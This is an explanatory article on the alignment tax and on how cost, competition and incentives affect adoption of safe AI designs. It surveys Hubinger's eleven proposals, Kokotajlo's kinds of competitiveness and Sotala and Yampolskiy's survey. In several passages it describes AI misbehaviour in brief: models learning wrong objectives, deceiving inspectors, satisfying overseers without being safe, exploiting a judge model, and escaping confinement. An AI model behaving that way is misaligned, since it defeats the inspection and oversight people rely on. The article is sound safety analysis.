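# How competitive cost and incentives affect whether safe AI designs are used

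## What decides whether a safe way of building AI is used?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level across most kinds of intellectual work. Many researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe, and have proposed ways to train, constrain or use advanced AI to prevent one. Whether a proposal would work is mainly a technical question. The people who build and control the most capable systems must also be willing to use it, which depends on what they would have to give up and what they stand to gain or lose.

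A useful proposal for safe AI has to compete with whatever people would otherwise build, because safety alone is easy to get. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, remarks in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead. The hard part is getting safety without giving up too much. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, makes a similar point about the proposal to do nothing, which has no chance of leading directly to catastrophe but does not change what would have happened by default. *Alignment is not all you need* raises the possibility that developers will implement a working solution badly, and adds that those who slow down for safety may fall behind less careful competitors.

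### Alignment, developers and controllers

In his 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano calls an AI system aligned when it is trying to do what people want. An aligned system can still make mistakes, and Christiano treats competence as a different problem. Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides alignment into two parts.

Outer alignment is about whether people would like the result if a system did perfectly on its training objective. A precise objective is easy to write for some tasks, such as Christiano's example of an AI that runs a company for maximum profit. Nobody knows how to write one for maintaining law and order, and a system that perfectly optimises a poor substitute will do the wrong thing.

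Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a system that pursues the objective it was trained on. For example, a program might be rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, with a red arrow marking the exit in every training maze. If the program learned to head for red arrows, it would still earn the full reward in training. But if the arrow were then moved, the program would go to the arrow instead of the exit. It would have learned the wrong objective even though the reward was for the right one.

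A full safety proposal must address both problems, and addressing each takes money or work. Human feedback can improve an objective, but people's time is expensive. Developers can also search a trained system for hidden aims, using tools that show its internal workings or inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. But they have to build the tools, run the searches and be willing to discard the system if they find any.

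The people who do the technical work often don't decide whether to bear those costs. Developers are companies and the researchers in them, while controllers are the people who can decide how an AGI is trained, constrained and deployed. Controllers may be executives, founders, a board or a government. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026 with five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A separate trust elects most of the board. According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, chief executive Dario Amodei and six other people will hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share. An engineer there may favour a safer training method, and an outside shareholder may lose money if the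 company skips it, but neither has the final say. A safety measure can therefore affect the company as a whole differently from the few people who decide whether to use it.

### The alignment tax

The extra money, developer time or computing power needed for an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one, along with any lost performance, is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary traces the term to Christiano's 2019 talk, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The alignment researcher Jan Leike later distinguished three separate taxes.

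If there is no alignment tax, the aligned system works as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning the system removes all of its usefulness, and people must choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. Christiano's spreadsheet is close to this second case. Most researchers expect a tax somewhere between these extremes, though they disagree a good deal about where.

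In *Aligning adds time*, a page from 2017, Yudkowsky estimated that a careful AI project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner. The estimate assumes that both projects have the same ideas and similar computing resources, and that the careful one hurries where it can. To count as careful, a project needs only a better than 25% chance of success. Yudkowsky supports the estimate with analogies to other kinds of engineering. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions did not matter, and NASA has produced almost bug-free code at a hundred times the normal cost per line. These analogies come mostly from fields where one failure is very expensive and engineers cannot fully test the finished product beforehand. Someone who expects AI developers to find and fix errors gradually, in systems already in use, has less reason to accept the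 estimate.

Others think the alignment tax could be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* draws on the idea that aligned behavior is a capability that larger models learn more easily, and suggests that people will prefer AI they can trust and cooperate with, which would make safety a selling point. The claim about people's preferences is a conjecture, but the possibility of a negative tax matters because developers need no persuading to adopt a safe design that also improves their product.

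Machine-learning papers now use the term "safety tax" more narrowly. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which concerns models that reason step by step before they answer, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If a model scored 80 before the training and 76 after it, the tax is 4 points; if the score stays level or rises, there is no tax. This definition is useful because researchers can measure the drop directly. But it leaves out the time and money spent on the safety training, so a company in a hurry may still skip a technique that has no tax in this sense.

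The encyclopedia entry *Alignment tax* summarises two ways of dealing with the tax from Christiano's talk. One is to get the relevant actors to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is for researchers to reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or finding ways to align the kinds that developers already use.

Christiano argues in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that if safe methods take many extra resources, then by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, and only coordination can prevent this. Rules are hard to enforce within a country, and coordination between countries is harder, since a country that holds back its own AI industry may be overtaken by a less prudent one. Christiano expects society to be able and willing to devote some extra resources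 to reliable alignment, but the more it requires, the harder coordination becomes. He therefore sets a demanding standard for technical work, which is that the share of resources spent on alignment should shrink towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

### Four kinds of competitiveness

A safe design can lose to a rival in different ways, and calling them all "cost" obscures the differences. Two writers distinguished these ways within a few months of each other in 2020.

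In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) calls an AI system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as rival systems. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it can be ready as soon as they are or not much later.

Hubinger uses two kinds of competitiveness. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want AGI for, which is close to Kokotajlo's sense of the term. Training competitiveness is whether the method of producing the system is about as efficient as rival methods. Hubinger's test is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead, so it combines money and time.

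Which kind of alignment tax matters most depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses in that world, even if its system is twice as capable at half the cost. In a world where billions of AGI systems gradually take over economic work, finishing early matters little, and the most popular designs have the best mix of price and performance. A slow but thorough safety method could therefore be hopeless in the first world but practical in the second. An estimate of the alignment tax is of little use without knowing whether the tax is in time, money or performance, and what sort of competition the developer faces.

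### When it pays a developer to be safe

Suppose for the moment that a developer cares only about its own gains and losses. It uses a safe design when the design's cost is below the developer's own expected benefit from it. Where the benefit consists of a lower risk of disaster, the condition is

$$c < \Delta p \times L_{\text{dev}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the design, $\Delta p$ is the amount by which it lowers the probability of disaster, and $L_{\text{dev}}$ is what the developer itself would lose in one. Society as a whole should want the design whenever $c < \Delta p \times L_{\text{soc}}$, where $L_{\text{soc}}$ counts everybody's losses, the developer's included.

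A safe design can be worth far more to society than it costs, yet not be worth the cost to its developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the design costs the developer 10 units and cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost the developer 500 units and society 100,000. The developer's expected benefit is 1% of 500, or 5 units, which is less than the design's cost. Society's expected benefit is 1% of 100,000, or 1,000 units, a hundred times the cost. The developer therefore rejects a design that society should clearly want, even though it has calculated its own costs and benefits correctly.

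Economists call the harm that someone's decision does to other people an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists externalities among the market failures in AI. Many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to spend on prevention when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Liability law exists partly to close this gap. If courts made the developer pay for the whole disaster, its loss would be 100,000 and it would buy the design. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses this limit, known in law as "judgment-proofness". A firm without enough assets to cover its potential liabilities faces a capped loss, and so takes too little care. The 500 in the example could be everything the developer owns.

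An AI catastrophe would also harm the developer, which makes AGI unlike a factory that pollutes somebody else's river. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this difference with a disaster that strikes all the competitors alike. Sharing in the disaster makes the developer's own loss larger, perhaps much larger if its leaders think of their own lives and families, but it does not make the developer take everyone else's losses into account.

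For smaller harms, the incentives look better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which suffer when the language model gives bad advice or insults a customer. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. Tsoy expressly leaves out catastrophic risks, and Trout's analysis suggests why the result may not apply to them. Market pressure encourages care when a product hurts its buyers, but does so much less for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders.

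Because an AI disaster would harm society far more than the developer, partial progress on safety can make things worse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "dangerous valley". Suppose, with the same losses as before, that an AI system would earn its developer 20 units but carries a 5% risk of disaster. The developer's expected loss is 25, so it doesn't deploy the system. If safety researchers then reduce the risk to 3%, the developer's expected loss falls to 15 and it deploys. Society now faces an expected loss of 3,000 from a system that posed no risk while it was unused.

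The adoption condition is a starting point, but it leaves out at least three things, one of which is competition. Although the example treats the cost of 10 as fixed, a six-month delay does little harm when no rival is close behind and may lose a company its whole position when one is. A developer may also reason that a competitor will run the same risk anyway, so its own restraint would lower the chance of disaster by much less than one percentage point. Researchers have used formal models of technology races to work out when such reasoning leads developers to cut safety.

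Developers can also have mistaken beliefs about $\Delta p$, since nobody can look it up and they act on their own estimates. A developer who thinks the design cuts the risk by three percentage points values it at 15 units and adopts it, while one who thinks it cuts the risk by a tenth of a point values it at half a unit. Errors can go either way, but Trout gives reasons, including overconfidence and the winner's curse, to expect developers to worry too little in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. The winner's curse arises because the firm that goes ahead with a risky project tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate of it.

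Finally, controllers have motives other than profit, and even weak ones could change the result. Suppose the controller gives some weight to other people's losses, which come to 99,500 in the example. The decision flips once that weight passes about half of one percent, because the loss the controller counts then exceeds 1,000 and the expected benefit exceeds 10. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note a similar effect between competing firms, which find it easier to hold back together if they count any of the losses to society. But a controller who wants power, or wants to be first, may value an AGI most for the things a safe design would stop it from doing.

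## How competitive are the eleven proposals that Hubinger compared?

Before 2020, most writing on safety proposals took one idea at a time or looked mainly at the training objective. Hubinger compared eleven complete proposals on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. All eleven would produce advanced AI through machine learning, much as people practised it in 2020. Hubinger left out proposals to replace machine learning with something safer, to gain a decisive advantage through some other technology, or to agree worldwide not to build advanced AI. The descriptions are Hubinger's own versions of the proposals, and Hubinger warns that their inventors might not endorse them.

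Doing nothing would be safe but useless, so Hubinger asks that a proposal reduce the overall risk. The finished system might do this by showing other developers how to build safe AI, by being strong enough to help with alignment research, or by giving its owners a large enough lead to make the world safer by other means. A system far weaker than its rivals would struggle to do any of this.

Each proposal combines a way of producing useful behaviour with a way of catching bad behaviour, and both cost money. After training, developers would search the model for hidden aims, mostly with transparency tools, which show its internal workings. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, compares discarding a bad model and training another to a mulligan, a free second shot in friendly golf, but developers have to pay for each new training run. If one run in four produces a model that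 passes inspection, a developer should expect to pay for four runs, and a method whose models almost never pass is uncompetitive however cheap each run is.

Relaxed adversarial training instead makes inspection part of training. An overseer, usually a person with a model's help, repeatedly estimates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training pushes that estimate down. This may take much more of the overseer's time, but it makes the model more likely to pass the inspection. However, the model may learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe, and its internals may become harder to read as a result.

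### Reinforcement learning among many agents

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. One proposal would use it to recreate the conditions that made humans cooperative. Developers would put many agents into a simulated world that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, and then inspect the resulting agents.

Hubinger expects the training to be expensive if the world is complex and hard to simulate, especially if the agents must also act in the real world. The agents need a great deal of experience, which they have to generate as they learn. Training a model to predict text is far simpler. The features that make a simulated world reward good conduct could also make it harder to simulate, in which case making the agents safer would directly raise the cost of training.

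The comparison with text prediction matters only if text prediction can reach the same abilities. If only reinforcement learning can produce a powerful system, every developer who wants one has to pay for reinforcement learning. Hubinger left this question open, and noted that a model might also acquire agency (the capacity to pursue goals through its own actions) by imitating people who have it.

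Performance depends on what the simulated world rewards. Agents that learn to answer questions well there may not be good at making decisions, learning a new job or controlling a robot's fingers, and people may want an AGI for all of these.

### Amplification

Five of the eleven proposals build on amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the model then learns from the result. Call the current model $M$, and write $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for the person and the model working together. The person receives a question, puts smaller questions to $M$, and uses the replies to write an answer. In the simplest version, training teaches the next model to imitate what the pair would have answered:

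$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$$

The new model can do alone what used to take a person and several calls to the old model. The person then works with the new model, which makes the pair stronger again, and the cycle repeats. With unlimited data and perfect training, the process would end with a model that answers questions as an enormous tree of people would, each consulting others who consult others in turn. Christiano calls this tree HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH").

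If each person in the tree passes on five smaller questions and there are four levels of helpers, a single answer takes 781 people. No company could pay for that, so amplification is affordable only if the model compresses the tree's work into a much smaller computation. Hubinger points out that this compression creates a safety risk. The overseer works with an earlier model and is always at least as strong as whatever the new model learned to imitate, but a model that compresses well may end up stronger than what it imitated, and the overseer could then miss a deception.

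Hubinger thinks imitating human language, with some techniques for learning from less data, is likely to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Amplification is therefore training-competitive if most of the money in AGI is in cognitive work and the models turn out transparent enough to pass inspection. Its performance depends on whether people can always break a problem they cannot solve into easier ones. If hard problems require insights that no group of people can reach by dividing up the work, more training will not enable the method to solve them.

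The other versions try to learn faster or to go beyond what people would have thought of:

- **Approval instead of imitation.** The model learns to produce answers that the person, with a model's help, will approve. Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so approval may be a richer training signal, and the model could offer ideas that no person would have had. It could also learn to sound convincing. When bad ideas take a long time to reveal themselves, the system will look more competitive at first than it is.
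- **An added reward.** The model imitates the pair as before, but also earns a reward when its answers help the person do well at some task in a simulated environment. This could speed up learning and teach long-term planning, though the developer has to pay for running the environment. If imitation takes over again towards the end of training, the gains last only where success at the task and good imitation go together.
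- **A second system that developers discard.** A separate agent learns by reinforcement with few restrictions. The main model learns to tell the person everything needed to understand and predict the agent, and the developers then deploy only the main model. They avoid restricting the agent's training much, but they have to train two systems, and a deceptive agent could do harm before they discard it.

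Planning ahead is a recurring difficulty for amplification. Hubinger's preferred safety check is for myopia, meaning that the model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the tree's answer, and ignores later consequences. A myopic model should have no reason to deceive anyone for future gain. Rewarding the model for results far in the future would make it more useful for long projects but also less myopic, so a developer who adds such a reward to keep up with rivals makes the safety check harder to pass.

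### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that wins. Hubinger's version lets each debater cross-examine earlier versions of the other and use transparency tools to check its opponent for deception. The judge can then settle questions too hard to answer unaided, provided that honest and helpful arguments tend to win.

Debate training resembles self-play, which had already produced very strong systems for Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. In those games a computer determines who won, so a system can play millions of rounds without waiting for a person. Debate needs a human judge, so the model gets fewer rounds and has to learn much more from each. Developers could replace the judge with a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts, but the debaters might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

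Hubinger finds a reason in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to think debate might perform better than approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling. Theorists have proved that arbitrarily strong debaters with cross-examination can convince a judge of limited computing power of the right answer to any problem in the class NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions may be so long that the judge would need exponential time just to read one. Comparable results for the other two proposals cover only NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But Hubinger adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical difference may be very small.

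### Reward modeling

People often find it easier to recognise good work than to define it. Reward modeling uses this by training two systems together. A reward model learns from human feedback to predict what people will rate highly, and an agent is trained to get high ratings from the reward model.

In the narrow form, the agent learns a single kind of task and stops when it meets a situation too unlike its training. People inspect the internals of both systems. Hubinger sees a training advantage over imitation because people only need to give feedback and never have to demonstrate the task. It was uncertain in 2020 whether this is the most efficient way to teach a vaguely defined task, since several other methods had the same aim. Narrowness is the weak point for performance, but a set of narrow systems competes well if general systems turn out to be impractical or the economy doesn't need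 them.

Recursive reward modeling removes the restriction to one task. Agents from earlier rounds help people evaluate the next agent, so people can give useful feedback on work they could not judge alone. The agents can learn long-term strategies and find ideas that no person would produce. According to Hubinger, these same abilities make the approach dangerous. If the models develop different objectives for the final output, they could compete to control it, which would make the system less useful as well as less safe.

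All this feedback looks like a heavy cost. A chess program that waited for human opinions on every move would lose to one that learned by playing itself. But chess has an automatic score, and people mostly need reward modeling for tasks that have none. The discussion under Kokotajlo's post on competitiveness also contains a useful point about how the cost scales: the overhead is small if running the reward function is cheap compared with training, or if only a minority of attempts need evaluation. Roughly,

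$$\text{overhead} = f \times r$$

where $f$ is the share of the agent's attempts that somebody or something evaluates, and $r$ is the cost of one evaluation relative to the cost of one attempt. If an evaluation costs as much as an attempt but only one attempt in ten needs it, the overhead is 10%. If a careful evaluation costs fifty times as much as an attempt, the same one-in-ten rate multiplies the total cost by six. Much therefore depends on how far models can learn from cheap signals and save the expensive judgments for a few cases.

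### Microscope AI and STEM AI

Two proposals would reduce the danger by having the AI do less than other systems do. One is microscope AI, in which developers train a model to predict some body of data and use transparency tools to confirm that it is only predicting, not searching for ways to achieve goals. The model never acts. Instead, people study its internals to learn what it has found out about the world, and make the decisions themselves.

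Hubinger expects the prediction half of microscope AI to be competitive, given the success of language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2. It was unknown how much extracting the knowledge would cost. Performance is more doubtful, because better-informed people would have to do the work of AI agents. That could work for an executive or a research director who makes a few very important decisions, since a person's time is a small part of the cost. Some customers may even pay extra to deal with a human. Microscope AI does not help with large numbers of small decisions that would be too expensive to hire people to make.

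STEM AI would learn only abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would use transparency tools to confirm that it never thinks about anything else. Without a model of human behaviour, it should have much more trouble deceiving anyone. Training would be competitive if machine learning does as well on hard scientific problems as on language or robotics, but Hubinger could not tell in 2020 whether it would. The system would have far fewer uses than a general one, but new medicines or nanotechnology could be worth more than all other uses of AI combined. A developer who wanted AGI for such discoveries might give up little by choosing STEM AI.

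Because STEM AI cannot think about people, it also cannot help to align other AI systems with them. If its discoveries speed up technology in general, they could make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer, so STEM AI could leave the world in more danger even if it succeeds commercially.

### Can more training make up for a weaker design?

Hubinger assesses training and performance separately, but some readers of the survey doubted that they are separate. If more training always improves a system, a developer can fix poor performance by spending more on training. The only thing to compare is then how quickly each design improves as spending rises.

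Christiano takes a related view of cost and performance in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. He prefers to describe a design as competitive with some percentage of overhead. He remarks that even for nuclear weapons, one can ask how much more an equally destructive campaign with conventional bombs would cost. But he thinks the measure works best for small steps. It is hard to imagine sensibly spending a thousand times more on the same technology, so nobody knows what that much money would buy.

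The reply to the objection is that most training methods level off. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Defenders of the objection answer that successive models in a family keep improving even though each one levels off. GPT-3, for example, cost more to train than GPT-2 and was much better.

Later work on language models supports the reply for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to training runs and finds that some design choices raise the ceiling a run approaches, while others only change how efficiently it gets there. A simplified curve of this kind is

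$$P(C) = \frac{A}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $P$ is performance, $C$ is the computing power spent on training, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing power that reaches half the ceiling, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises.

Take an unsafe design with $A = 80$, $C_{\text{mid}} = 1$ and $B = 1$. A safe design that differs only in having $C_{\text{mid}} = 2$ needs exactly twice the computing power to match it at every level. This is a pure training cost, and a rich developer can pay it. Now take a safe design that is just as efficient but has a ceiling of 60:

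| Computing power spent on the unsafe design | Its performance | Computing power the safe design needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 8 |
| 3 | 60 | No amount is enough |

At low levels of performance the objection seems right, because the weaker design just looks twice as expensive. At higher levels it costs four times as much, and soon no amount of spending is enough for it to match the stronger design. A developer needs to know whether a safe design only costs more or has a lower limit on its performance, and early trials may not show this. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes two runs in which the one that looked more promising at first ended up performing worse. A small experiment could therefore make a safe design look better or worse than it would be at full scale.

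How much extra spending can improve performance depends on the proposal. If a larger model can reach higher performance, as GPT-3 did, then spending more still helps, and the objection largely applies to amplification and reward modeling. It is weak against microscope AI, because a system that never acts can't handle a million customer calls however much it is trained. Hubinger's distinction also helps designers decide what to fix. A design that would perform badly even after perfect training needs a stronger objective, while one that is too hard to train needs a better training process.

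### One design in three different worlds

Whether a design is too costly also depends on the competition it faces. Kokotajlo rates three approaches to alignment in three imaginary futures, but presents the ratings only as illustrations and "hot takes".

Kokotajlo also imagines a third scenario, the "Final Conflict", in which powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost ten years, mostly through propaganda, alliances and cold warfare. Performance matters far more than price here, because the faction with the cleverest AI advisers can defeat a richer one.

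**Value learning** trains the best available AI systems to have human values. Kokotajlo thinks it would add little cost and reduce performance only a little. But it is hard to get right and would probably arrive late. It suits a gradual takeover, where developers have time to perfect it and then add it to the systems they already use. In a sudden takeoff, it would probably arrive after somebody else had won.

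**Amplification** gets nearly the opposite rating. Kokotajlo expects it to be ready fairly soon but to cost more and perform less well. In a sudden takeoff, neither weakness matters much, because the system only has to be good enough to start improving itself, and a project that close to decisive power could attract huge investment, perhaps by becoming a government programme. Over decades of ordinary competition, the same weaknesses could drive it out of the market.

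**Impact regularisation** changes current designs so that an AI system avoids having large effects on the world. It would be cheap and could be ready fairly soon. Businesses in a gradually changing economy might be content with it, because much useful work doesn't require large effects. It would be close to useless to a government in a Final Conflict, because a system that avoids large effects could not help the government win.

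Some of these ratings are open to dispute. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, a supporter of amplification says that it aims to come within about 10% of its rivals on cost and performance combined, but admits that the best version then available was neither competitive nor reliably aligned at larger scales. Another comment suggests that doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the gradual economy, or to a hundredth in the conflict. A safe system half as intelligent as its rival could then stay in business in the gradual economy by charging a quarter as much, but in the conflict it would have to cost 99% less, which few safety methods could achieve.

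Delay and expense can also occur separately for AI safety as a whole. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, which concerns AI built with roughly today's methods, imagines one world where safe systems are available as soon as unsafe ones but cost substantially more, and another where they eventually cost the same but nobody knows how to build them during a dangerous early period. The essay treats the delay as the greater worry because extra money cannot easily shorten it, whereas a rich company or a government could decide to pay a high price.

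Kokotajlo also sees a danger in having too much time. Over a long period, many designs appear and small differences in cost and performance add up, so systems that sacrifice something people value for a slight advantage could gradually take over. But if control of the future goes to whoever finishes first, alignment work may not be done in time. He therefore suggests hoping for a contest in which speed matters moderately. He later added that even in a sudden takeoff, if there are only a few major projects and responsible people run them, they might wait for a safer design rather than simply race to finish first.

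### What had changed by 2026

Most of Hubinger's verdicts depend on which training methods would prove powerful and what people would want AGI to do, and some of these questions have since been settled. The table compares the main doubts about each family with what happened later.

| Family | What could make it uncompetitive | What has happened since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning among many agents | Realistic worlds cost too much, or don't teach every skill people want | Companies use reinforcement learning heavily, but mainly on language models and not to recreate human evolution |
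| Amplification | Imitation learns too slowly, models fail inspection, or people cannot split up hard problems | Models help to evaluate and train other models, but companies have not adopted the full method |
| Debate | Human judges are slow, or persuasive falsehoods win | Researchers have tested it with language models, mostly as an experimental method |
| Narrow reward modeling | People want general systems | Training on human feedback became standard, without the narrowness |
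| Recursive reward modeling | One method must teach many vague tasks, or the models struggle for control | Developers use models to help people judge difficult work |
| Microscope AI | Knowledge is hard to extract, or people are too slow to act on it | Researchers use transparency tools mainly to inspect models that people also use directly |
| STEM AI | It cannot do most of the work people want | Specialised models succeeded in some sciences, while general ones overtook them in competition mathematics |

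Reward modeling was the most widely adopted. OpenAI used human comparisons of answers to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022, and other companies took up similar methods. Anthropic and others then had models supply some of the feedback, an approach that draws partly on amplification and recursive reward modeling. But companies left out the proposal's narrow limits, applying the technique to general systems from the start, and they did not require a thorough inspection of the model's internals before release. Developers had a commercial reason to pay for human feedback because it made the models more helpful, but they had much less reason to adopt limits that would have made the product less useful.

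Reinforcement learning proved affordable in a form that Hubinger had only partly foreseen. Language models first learn from human text, which gives them some ability to act by imitation, as he had suggested might happen. From 2024, companies added large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This avoids the expense of simulating a whole society, but it also loses the rewards for honesty and cooperation that the simulation was meant to provide.

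AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, showed that a specialised scientific model can be very valuable, but in mathematics general models caught up quickly. Specialised systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five, and such models have since gone far beyond competition problems. STEM AI was supposed to be safe because it would know little about people, whereas these general models learned from huge amounts of human writing. A developer who wants the best model for mathematics now has little commercial reason to confine it to mathematics.

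Demand for systems that act has also been strong, and by 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that write software, browse the web and make purchases for their users. These agents mostly make frequent, low-cost decisions, the kind of work Hubinger thought microscope AI was least suited to. A company that sold only insights for people to read would have to leave that market to its rivals.

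## What do other surveys say about whether their proposals would be adopted?

Hubinger compared how well designs could compete, but not whether companies and governments would agree to use them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an older and broader survey, deals with adoption more directly. It appeared online in December 2014, years before large language models, and cites more than 300 works. It covers laws and other social measures as well as technical designs, and divides the proposals into three classes.

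| Class | Proposals in it | Most promising, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Societal measures | Doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, giving up the technology | Regulation and human enhancement |
| External constraints | Confining an AGI, or having other AGIs police it | Confinement, for systems of limited intelligence |
| Internal design | AGIs that only answer questions, learn human values, resemble human minds, prove their own changes safe, or have motives that make them easier to control | In the medium term, question-answering systems and controllable motives; in the long term, value learning, with human-like designs as a fallback |

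Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a proposal needs some way to ensure that nearly all AGIs, not just some, are either safe or unable to do much damage. This is hard to achieve even if each project is likely to use a safe design. If ten projects build AGI and each independently has a 90% chance of using a safe design, the chance that all ten do is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A law or a shared standard could raise that figure by influencing all ten at once.

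### Constraints that make an AGI less useful

External constraints on an AGI usually block some useful actions along with the harmful ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy reason that an unconstrained AGI would be more useful to its creators, which makes it less likely that every project will apply the constraints. They also report a consensus that such constraints might buy time with less advanced AGIs but would not work on a superintelligent one. A developer would therefore give up usefulness for protection that weakens as the system improves.

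They still see a use for confinement, which means running an AGI in a closed environment with limited access to the outside world. A project that reached AGI unexpectedly might have had no reason to invest in security beforehand. If cheap, easy-to-use confinement software already existed, the project would be more likely to take precautions, and so would teams that doubt the danger.

Developers might adopt a safe design if it cost much less, even if they became no more worried about AGI. In the first section's example, a developer who thought that a safe design would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point valued it at half a unit. A team that sceptical would refuse to build its own confinement system for 10 units but might install a ready-made one for 0.2.

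Sotala and Yampolskiy are cautious about recommending such tools, because a team might run an elementary confinement procedure and think it had done its duty. Confinement added to a finished AGI is also much less reliable than confinement the designers planned from the start. A careless project is therefore most likely to adopt one of the weakest forms of confinement.

### Safe designs that lose to other designs

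Some of the survey's doubts about internal designs also concern competition. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect close copies of the human mind to lose out to less human designs that are more efficient and easier to modify. Even so, an AGI built to resemble a human mind might learn human values more easily than other systems, and copying mechanisms from the brain could be easier than defining those values formally. They also mention a worry, much like Kokotajlo's, that the AGIs least burdened with goals such as respecting human values might win out over long periods of competition.

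AGI could arrive before mind uploading, which would copy a human brain into a computer. Uploading might require simulating the brain in great detail, whereas AGI developers could choose principles that run efficiently on existing hardware. If uploading came first, an uploaded research team could run at many times human speed and perhaps finish its safety work before anyone caught up, without having to trade safety for speed. According to the survey, such a team would also hold tremendous power and would have to be extremely trustworthy.

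### Regulating AGI or giving it up

Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation even though they give many reasons why it might fail. Nobody has a clear test for where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins, and industries with money at stake would lobby over the rules. A single country that refused to cooperate could cause a catastrophe, and restraint elsewhere might encourage it to work faster. Developers could also follow the letter of the law while privately treating it as a nuisance. But they think an arms race would be one of the worst possible scenarios, and governments have regulated many other technologies internationally. They leave open which kind of regulation would work best.

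One of the obstacles, secrecy, now looks smaller than in 2014. Several writers thought that a country could develop AGI in secret far more easily than nuclear weapons, although the survey noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments that others might detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers have since announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A project of that size is hard to hide, though it is much harder to find out how carefully its developers work than to find out that it exists.

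In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy reject relinquishment, or giving up the technology, as not viable. Supporters of relinquishment had pointed to China, which gave up seafaring in the 1400s, to Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s, and to the Western countries that stopped using the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They know of no general-purpose technology that people have given up for good. The point about substitutes also suggests how technical work could help regulation, because governments can more easily restrict a dangerous design if a safe one can do most of the same tasks.

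### Later surveys

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) organises its material by technical problem, such as how to give a system the right goals, keep it correctable and understand its decisions. It does not assess what the design ideas would cost or who would use them. For example, it describes a method in which a neural network, trained on examples from a person, blocks catastrophic actions while another system is learning. The method prevented all catastrophes in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. A developer would also want to know how many hours of human work it took and how much it slowed the learning.

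In discussing policy, the review cites Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, on incentives. He argues that outside rules can backfire by making researchers look for ways around them, and that it would be better to cultivate social norms that make developers want to build safe AI. Everitt and colleagues also say that solutions to safety problems often have near-term benefits. These could offset some of the cost, but the review does not estimate how much.

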